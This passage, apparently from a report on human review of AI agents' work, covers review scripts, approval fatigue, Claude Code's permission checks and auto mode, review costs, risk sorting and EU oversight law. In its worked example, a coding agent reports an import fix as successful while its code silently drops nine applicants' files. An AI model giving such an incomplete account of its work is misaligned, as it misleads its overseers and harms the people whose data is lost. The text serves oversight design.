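The theory can explain why the script that Mäkitalo and colleagues tested failed. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the students already knew how to carry out the steps it prescribed, so reading the prompts was wasted effort. Yet the boxes for claims, grounds and qualifications also give guidance at the lowest level, and in a later experiment with 48 participants, people who used them thought about the material more deeply and learned more about argument. Presumably, students knew how to analyse a case but not how to build an argument. That explanation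 fits, but we are inferring what the students could already do from how well the scripts worked. Unless researchers measure people's skills beforehand, the principle can account for almost any result.

A company can do better by testing its reviewers first. Kollar, Fischer and Slotta measured their students' internal scripts by having them analyse a written discussion. A company could give each recruiter a flawed review of an old shortlist and ask what the reviewer should have done differently. A recruiter who answers "compare the claim about her team with the CV" probably doesn't need a prompt that explains how to test a claim.

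But the experienced recruiter may still skip the test when she has twenty shortlists to approve before lunch. The principle of the right level is about learning, and experienced people may need a script to interrupt their habits as much as beginners do. Entering the number of files teaches her nothing, but it could stop her from approving a list that leaves out nine applicants.

This suggests sorting the steps of a review script by their purpose. Prompts that teach a skill should be removed once the person has learned it, while steps that protect against a lapse should stay as long as the lapse is possible, even for experienced reviewers. No experiment has tested this division directly, but it spares experts the instruction meant for beginners and still allows for experts getting careless.

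### Taking prompts away

The obvious way to remove teaching prompts is to fade them, or withdraw them gradually. Fischer and colleagues expect fading to help because people build new habits by using a script repeatedly, and then need the chance to direct their own work. The experiments they cite suggest that fading works only if people keep using the method once the prompts are gone.

In an experiment that Wecker and Fischer published in 2011, students wrote counterarguments in an online discussion with prompts that either stayed or gradually disappeared. Students whose prompts disappeared learned more about how to argue, but only when their partners monitored whether they still followed the method. In a second experiment, the researchers gradually removed prompts without this monitoring and found no benefit.

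In a third study, students spent several weeks learning how to search together for information about genetic engineering. The software removed prompts according to how many searches a student had done, regardless of the searches' quality. These students learned the method no better than students who kept the prompts throughout. In a fourth study, the software brought prompts back when the quality of a discussion fell. Pairs with adaptive prompts did better than pairs with permanent prompts or none, but the study compared only three pairs with three others, which is far too few to rely on.

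For a review team, the results suggest removing a prompt when a recruiter's work shows that she no longer needs it, rather than after a fixed number of shortlists. A colleague could then read a few of her reviews each week to see whether she still compares claims with the CVs. The software could also record which applications she opened, though opening a file doesn't prove that she read it. The experiments were mainly about how well students learn a method, so the company would still have to test whether its recruiters keep catching errors.

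Agostini, Serbati and colleagues (2026), in *When ChatGPT joins the team*, studied the effect of withdrawing the AI itself. In a single session, 102 trainee teachers (average age 39) worked in 21 groups on two lesson-design tasks. ChatGPT gave feedback as a group member until the researchers withdrew it, and they found no detectable decline in the next phase. This was clearest for the teachers' knowledge of technology, and the quality of the lesson plans also stayed stable.

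That is mildly reassuring, but a few hours with an AI are unlikely to erode a skill built up over years. The lower detection rates in the colonoscopy study, by contrast, came from clinics where doctors used AI in their ordinary work. The teachers had also practised by the time they worked without ChatGPT, which could have hidden a small decline. In some groups, members built less on each other's ideas while ChatGPT took part. A company that withdraws a prompt or an AI critic shouldn't draw conclusions from how reviewers perform the next day.

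### Letting reviewers adjust the script

A company could avoid many of these decisions by letting reviewers change the script themselves. This would preserve their sense of choice, and experienced reviewers often know which prompts they don't need. But reviewers might also remove prompts that would help them.

Claude Code is a large-scale example of how people use such freedom. Its users can write rules that let certain commands run without a permission request. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule by hand, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any code. 62% of users had at some point switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks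 off.

Some of these choices were surely reasonable, such as when the agent was working on a test machine with nothing valuable on it. But every request takes the user a few seconds and dangerous commands are rare, so people will tend to check less. Recruiters might do the same with the file count, which is dull and nearly always matches.

A reasonable compromise is to let recruiters reword and reorder prompts, add their own, and switch off the ones that teach skills they already have. The company would keep control of the one or two steps that protect against a serious lapse.

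### When approval becomes a reflex

A prompt can also lose its effect while still on the screen. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The falling refusal rates among Anthropic's testers fit this pattern.

Anthropic also ran the same dangerous commands through auto mode, its automatic checker. Auto mode blocked 89% of them, while the testers blocked 13.6%, and its block rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. Readers can work out how the two checks overlapped from the published totals.

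| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

If both had checked every command and either could stop it, they would have caught 943 of 1,053, or 89.6%. The human check would have added about half a percentage point, although the records would list two separate checks.

The comparison favours the software in some respects. All the planted commands were plainly dangerous, the kind auto mode is built to detect. Anthropic doesn't report how often auto mode would have blocked harmless commands in the same sessions, and without that number nobody can calculate auto mode's sensitivity. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant requests for approval won't produce safe behaviour, but points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through.

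Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that an AI model graded as seriously harmful and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen differently for risky work.

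Although a shortlist is harder to judge automatically than a command that deletes a database, software can easily compare the number of files with the number of applicants in the trace, as reliably on the two-hundredth shortlist as on the first. The recruiter then needs to see the result only when the numbers differ, which leaves her more attention for questions that software can't answer, such as whether Holt's experience is good enough for this job.

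If auto mode blocks the agent three times in a row, or twenty times in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A company could similarly give routine shortlists a short review and bring back the full script when the automatic comparison keeps finding problems.

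Adding another prompt after every missed error is probably the worst response to approval fatigue, because each new prompt gives people one more thing to click through and may weaken the existing ones. A recruiter who answers a prompt carelessly may have learned the skill so well that the question seems pointless, or she may have stopped reading it. The company should remove the prompt in the first case, and change how the check works or automate it in the second. Her answers look the same in both cases, so before changing anything, the company needs to find out whether she still catches the error the prompt is there to prevent.

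### Rules for adding, dropping and restoring steps

These rules combine the evidence with a good deal of inference. The last column gives the basis for each one.

| Decision | Rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Add a step only for a specific error that reviewers miss | Experiments with students, in which prompts had narrow effects |
| Add | Give beginners detailed prompts for one activity at a time | Averages from studies of students, with no significant differences by number of activities |
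| Add | Use software for checks that need no judgment | One company's experiment with dangerous commands; inference for other work |
| Add | Remove an old compulsory step when adding a new one | Inference from approval fatigue |
| Drop | Remove a teaching prompt when the person's work shows the skill | Theory, one null result for removal by number of uses, and one very small favourable study |
| Drop | Have a colleague check that the person still uses the method | One favourable experiment with students, and one null result without such checks |
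| Drop | Keep steps that protect against serious lapses, even for experts | Theory; no direct test |
| Restore | Bring a step back when a reviewer misses planted errors of the kind it covers | Inference |
| Restore | Change the form of a step that people had stopped reading | Inference |

Restoring a step should be quick and temporary, because a few misses may be bad luck. A recruiter who normally catches 80% of planted errors will miss at least two out of five about a quarter of the time. If two misses bring back a prompt for the next ten shortlists, a false alarm is only a small inconvenience, but she will have good reason to resent the test if they send her back to the beginners' script for three months.

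The company should also show the recruiter the error before it restores the prompt. Fischer and colleagues cite an experiment with 177 science students in which students who had failed to solve a complicated problem in a group later did better alone on a similar problem than students who hadn't failed. They suggest that failure leads people to rearrange their internal scripts, though not automatically. Once the recruiter sees that she approved a list with nine applicants missing, the company can ask her which check would have found them. If she names the count herself, she may need only the reminder.

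## A complete review script, with its time and cost

Suppose a company's software for importing job applications crashes whenever it meets a scan it can't read, and the company asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent edits a few lines, runs the tests and reports that the import now runs to the end on the folder of 80 files. That is true, but it does so because the new code skips nine scans without telling anyone, so those nine applicants are missing from any list a recruiter sees.

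The script in this table is for a team that reviews such changes. A lead reviewer is responsible for the decision, and a critic looks for faults using different evidence. Each step has some evidence or a plausible reason behind it, but nobody has tested the combination.

| Phase | Who, and for how long | What they see | Prompt | Record | Rule for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Expect | Lead, 4 minutes | The task and the old code, but not the agent's change | What must be true of a correct change, and where is it most likely to go wrong? | One to three conditions that someone can check | The change opens when the lead saves a condition |
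| 2. Check | Lead, 7 minutes | The change, the trace, the tests and the input files | Which steps does the result depend on? Copy the line of code, test or data that supports each. | A line for each step, or "no such line", and a provisional verdict | The lead saves the verdict |
| 3. Criticise | Critic, 5 minutes | The task, the change, the input and the output, but not the trace or the lead's notes | What is the most likely fault, and is it real? Explain any difference between what went in and what came out. | A fault with evidence, or a list of what the critic checked, and a provisional verdict | The critic saves the verdict |
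| 4. Decide | Both, 2 minutes each | Everything | Where do we differ, and which fact would settle it? | Approve, reject or send back, with the reason | Both agree, or a third person decides |

The script takes 20 minutes of staff time, 13 for the lead and 7 for the critic. The two can work in parallel until phase 4.

For the import fix, the lead might write in phase 1 that every file must either become an application or appear on a list of failures. In phase 2, the lead looks for the test behind the agent's claim about all 80 files and finds one that checks only whether the program finishes. The critic, who hasn't read the agent's account, sees that 80 files produced 71 applications. Software could compare those numbers, but it couldn't tell skipped scans from duplicates that the import is supposed to drop, so a person has to explain the difference. The lead and the critic send the change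 back and ask for a list of unreadable files.

The lead writes conditions because four minutes is too short to write a rival fix. The agent doesn't see either reviewer's notes, since a model may repeat what it has been shown. A lead who reliably catches planted errors can stop copying lines, but every critic must still explain the numbers. If the agent produces an analysis instead of code, the critic can recalculate one important figure from the source data.

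### When the reviewers disagree

When the lead and the critic disagree, they write down the fact that would settle the matter, and whoever can check it faster gets five minutes to do so. Arguing longer probably won't help, because the judges who discussed AI debates in groups became no more accurate.

If they still disagree, a third person who knows the software reads the task and the change, records a verdict, and only then opens the two sets of notes. Software removes the names from the notes so the third person can't defer to the more senior colleague. That verdict is final unless the change would do something irreversible, such as deleting records. In that case, a single objection backed by evidence blocks the change until somebody answers it.

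Meanwhile, the change stays out of the live system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a website where the agent can propose edits but has no technical means of publishing a page or writing to the live database.

If one full review in five ends in such a dispute and takes another 15 minutes, the average rises from 20 minutes to 23.

### A five-minute version

One reviewer works alone on changes that would do little harm and are easy to undo. In the first minute, the reviewer reads the task and writes down one thing that would make the change unacceptable. For the next three minutes, the reviewer looks for that thing in the change and its output, with the input and output item counts side by side on the screen. In the last minute, the reviewer approves the change, sends it back or passes it on for full review, and names the line or number behind the decision.

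A reviewer who is unsure when the time runs out must pass the change to someone else. Otherwise, reviewers would approve the hardest cases just because they ran out of time.

### What the minutes buy

The figures in this calculation are invented. An agent produces 200 outputs a week, and 20 of them are wrong. A quick review takes 5 minutes and catches 30% of errors, while the full script takes 20 minutes and catches 60%. The company could also use the full script only on the 50 outputs that look riskiest, which contain 10 of the 20 errors, and review the other 150 quickly.

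| Procedure | Minutes a week | Errors caught | Errors missed | Extra minutes per extra error caught, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick review of all 200 | 1,000 | 6 | 14 | – |
| Full script for 50, quick review for 150 | 1,750 | 9 | 11 | 250 |
| Full script for all 200 | 4,000 | 12 | 8 | 750 |

The mixed procedure takes 750 more minutes than quick review and catches three more errors. Extending the full script to the remaining 150 outputs takes another 2,250 minutes and also catches three more errors. A company that compared only the first row with the last would calculate an average of 500 minutes per extra error caught and overlook the mixed procedure, which takes 250.

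Which procedure is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a missed error. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026), a mathematical model of AI-assisted work, treats missed errors as repair jobs that return to the same team. In one of its examples, the average repair takes about 140 minutes. With repairs of that length, even the quick review wouldn't save the team time, because it takes 167 minutes for each error caught. The reason to review would then be the harm that missed errors do outside the team, such as leaving nine people's applications unread. If the company treats that harm as equivalent to ten hours of work per error, the mixed procedure is worthwhile but full review of everything is not.

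The calculation covers only one round of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 code review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with code written by people. Sending work back also takes time. At Google, an author actively works for about 60 minutes on the average change between requesting review and submitting it, according to *Beyond Code Generation* (2026). When the author is an agent, someone on the team may have to do part of that work.

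### If the company guesses the risk badly

The mixed procedure depends on picking the right 50 outputs. If the company chose them at random, they would contain about five errors instead of ten.

| Errors among the 50 chosen | Errors caught by the mixed procedure | Minutes per extra error, compared with quick review of all | Minutes per extra error if the company then extends the full script to all |
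|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10.5 | 167 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 9 | 250 | 750 |
| 5 (same as random) | 7.5 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 1,250 | 417 |

There were only two errors among the 50, so the company is doing its most careful work on its safest outputs and would do better to choose outputs at random.

The "low risk" label can also make reviewers less careful. If they catch only 10% of the errors in the quick pile as a result, the mixed procedure catches seven errors in total, and each extra error takes 750 minutes to catch. The result is the same if reviewers stay alert but the full script catches only 40% of errors instead of 60%. A company should therefore measure both catch rates with planted errors before relying on this kind of calculation.

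### Choosing the outputs for full review

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta sorts code changes by risk on a very large scale, using a system called RADAR that lets some changes go live without a human reviewer. Most AI-written changes must first pass fixed rules, a risk score and a review by a language model. The model must rate its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher and find nothing on a list of danger signs. The risk threshold depends on the source of the change. By default, only the safest 20% of changes from most AI tools qualify, but for approved types of AI task the safest 50% do. To be approved, a type of task must go 60 days without causing an incident. Changes that RADAR accepts wait before going live so that a person can still reject them.

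RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes. They caused incidents at one fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and engineers reversed them a third as often. But RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble, so we can't conclude from these rates that software reviews as well as people do. Meta also loosened the threshold for some changes from the safest 25% to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues don't give separate incident rates for before and after, so we can't tell whether the looser threshold led to more incidents.

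A good risk score would help a lot. Adams and colleagues say Meta's score aims, for example, to catch 60% of the changes that cause incidents by flagging 10% of all changes. For the invented team, a score that accurate would place 12 of the 20 errors among 20 outputs. Full review of those 20 and quick review of the rest would take 1,300 minutes and catch 9.6 errors, at 83 minutes per extra error. The 60% figure is an aim, not a measured result, and incidents are only one kind of error.

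Smaller companies will probably start with simple rules. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) recommends flagging changes that add more than 500 lines and rejecting complex changes that come without a plan. Such a rule may predict how much work a review will take, but it would have sent the import fix to quick review because the fix was only a few lines long. The company also needs to ask what a change touches and whether anyone would notice if it failed, because a change that can silently lose people's data deserves full review at any length.

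*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that misclassified risk could be a critical weakness of such sorting and suggests that someone review the sorting decisions too. Random checks are slow, since fully reviewing five outputs a week from the quick pile would find about one error every five weeks. Applying the sorting rule to past mistakes is faster. If the rule flags a quarter of all outputs, about 10 of 40 known errors would land in the risky pile by chance. Finding 20 there would be good evidence that the rule works, but finding 12 would not. Random checks are still useful for finding kinds of error that nobody has discovered yet.

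A company can also divide up the case itself. In *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026), an AI model rated scientific papers on ten aspects, such as originality and the strength of the evidence. With human judgments on only three of the ten, a statistical model predicted a paper's average review score almost as well as with all ten. It worked best to ask humans about aspects that mattered for the score and on which their judgments varied in ways the AI's ratings didn't follow. Choosing aspects by importance alone worked much worse. An AI that was always too generous by the same amount did little harm, because the statistical model could correct for it.

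Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the human judgments from existing reviews, which probably makes the result look better than it would be in practice. They also predicted scores and didn't count missed errors. A review team can still use the idea by having reviewers spend little time on aspects that software already judges well, such as formatting, and more on what a change leaves out.

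### Time, authority and the price of delay

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that a person can oversee an AI system effectively only if they can change the outcome, know enough about the situation, have the self-control to act on their own judgment, and want to do the job properly. A script helps mostly with knowledge and somewhat with attention, and the employer has to provide the rest.

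Suppose four reviewers have ten hours a week each for this work, or 2,400 minutes in total. The mixed procedure uses 73% of that. The full script for everything would need 167%, so the backlog would grow every week. Waiting times rise steeply well before a team reaches 100%. In the model by Bartolucci and Vivo, the average wait is proportional to

*ρ* ÷ (1 − *ρ*)

where *ρ* is the share of the team's capacity in use, provided the mix of work stays the same. If the agent's output grows by a quarter, *ρ* rises from 0.73 to 0.91 and changes wait nearly four times as long.

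Reviewers under that pressure check less. A check is worth making only if the chance of error seems high enough to justify the effort. Bartolucci and Vivo show that a long queue raises this threshold, because every minute spent on one output delays all the others. In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common, the queue gets more congested, and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. Reviewers then skip outputs with a one-in-four chance of being wrong, even though there are now more of them.

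This is a model, not an observation of real reviewers, but it suggests that careless checking can be a sensible response to overload, which reminders won't fix. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk. When the team reaches that maximum, the company should make the agent wait or move low-risk work to automatic checks.

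Authority means that a rejection stops the change. Reviewers must also be able to pause the agent, withdraw its access and undo what it has already done. A manager may overrule them, but should have to do so in writing and under their own name. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt they knew less and had less to do with the crash than those with one. A reviewer whose rejections are always overruled may likewise stop feeling responsible for what goes live.

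Reviewers have a reason to avoid delays because they hear about a held-up release the same afternoon, while an error may surface months later and become someone else's problem. The company can change this by pausing the deadline while an objection is open and by not ranking reviewers by the number of outputs they approve. It should also treat a well-argued rejection as good work even when the rejected change turns out to have been correct.

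### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act legally requires some of these conditions for "high-risk" systems. *Article 14* requires that people can oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, much as the lead and the critic each record a verdict.

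*Article 26*, also on the Commission's website, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention time or deadlines, though "support" could reasonably include both.

As of December 2026, these rules do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026, in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses named in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*. The recruiter's agent would probably be high-risk, since Annex III covers systems that filter job applications and evaluate candidates. An agent that only writes code usually would not be.

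Awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement, because people can know about the bias and still miss nine scans. Effective oversight is a stronger requirement, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily check it. Most of the technical standards meant to spell out the rules for high-risk systems were still unfinished in October 2026. A seeded-error test with a count of false alarms would be reasonable evidence that oversight works, although Article 14 doesn't require one.

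### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such policies can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on governments' use of algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

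According to Green, most research shows that people can't do what these policies expect of them. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they really were. American judges often override algorithms that assess defendants, but typically in harmful ways, such as detaining people the algorithm recommended for release.

Green argues that requiring a human check is harmful if the check doesn't work, because it makes a flawed system look safe enough to use and shifts blame onto the people doing the check. After a false facial recognition match led to the arrest of an innocent man in Detroit, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. Yet the investigators hadn't chosen the system, which the chief himself admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

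Green finds the same problem in a ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court. The court let judges consider a computed risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It then upheld a sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them.

Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show by experiment that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve.

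One reply is that oversight can improve. Green agrees and names cognitive forcing as a promising method, but he doubts that training and design can fully solve the problem. The four conditions for effective oversight also suggest that improvement is possible, since some failures he describes may come from a lack of knowledge or power that an institution could supply. This reply doesn't justify a policy that requires a human reviewer without supplying either.

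A better reply is that his evidence comes largely from predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which a judge can't check when making the decision. A reviewer can check code by running the import and counting what comes out, which may be much easier than writing the code. The objection is therefore weaker where outputs can be checked, but just as strong when the recruiter's agent predicts who will do well in a job.

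None of this answers Green's point that good oversight can't justify a system that nobody should use. The invented team has a milder version of this problem, because eight wrong outputs get through each week even when every output gets the full script. If the company can't accept eight, it needs a better agent or no agent at all. If it halved the agent's error rate, so that 10 of 200 outputs were wrong, quick review alone would let seven through and take 1,000 minutes a week instead of 4,000. A company should therefore decide in advance at what error rate it will withdraw the agent, so that having a review script doesn't become the reason to keep the agent.

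### Failures, their traces in the records, and repairs

Most of these signs can have an innocent explanation, so the team should look at a few cases before changing anything.

| Failure | How it shows in the records | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The lead writes conditions as a formality | The same sentence appears for unrelated changes | Ask for a condition that names a file or result in this change |
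| The critic follows the lead | The two never disagree, and they miss the same planted errors | Hide the notes until both have saved a verdict, and change the pairs |
| The risk rule picks the wrong outputs | Past errors land in the quick pile about as often as chance would put them there | Rewrite the rule, and choose at random until it works |
| The team has too much work | Waiting times rise while minutes per review fall | Limit what the agent may submit |
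| Reviewers have no real authority | Rejected changes go live without a written reason | Make the manager who overrules a rejection sign for it |
| Delay costs reviewers more than errors do | Rejections become rare just before deadlines | Pause the deadline while an objection is open |
| Reviewers reject too much | They catch more planted errors but also reject more correct outputs | Require evidence with every objection |
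| The script protects a bad agent | The same kind of error comes back week after week | Fix the agent or stop using it for that task |
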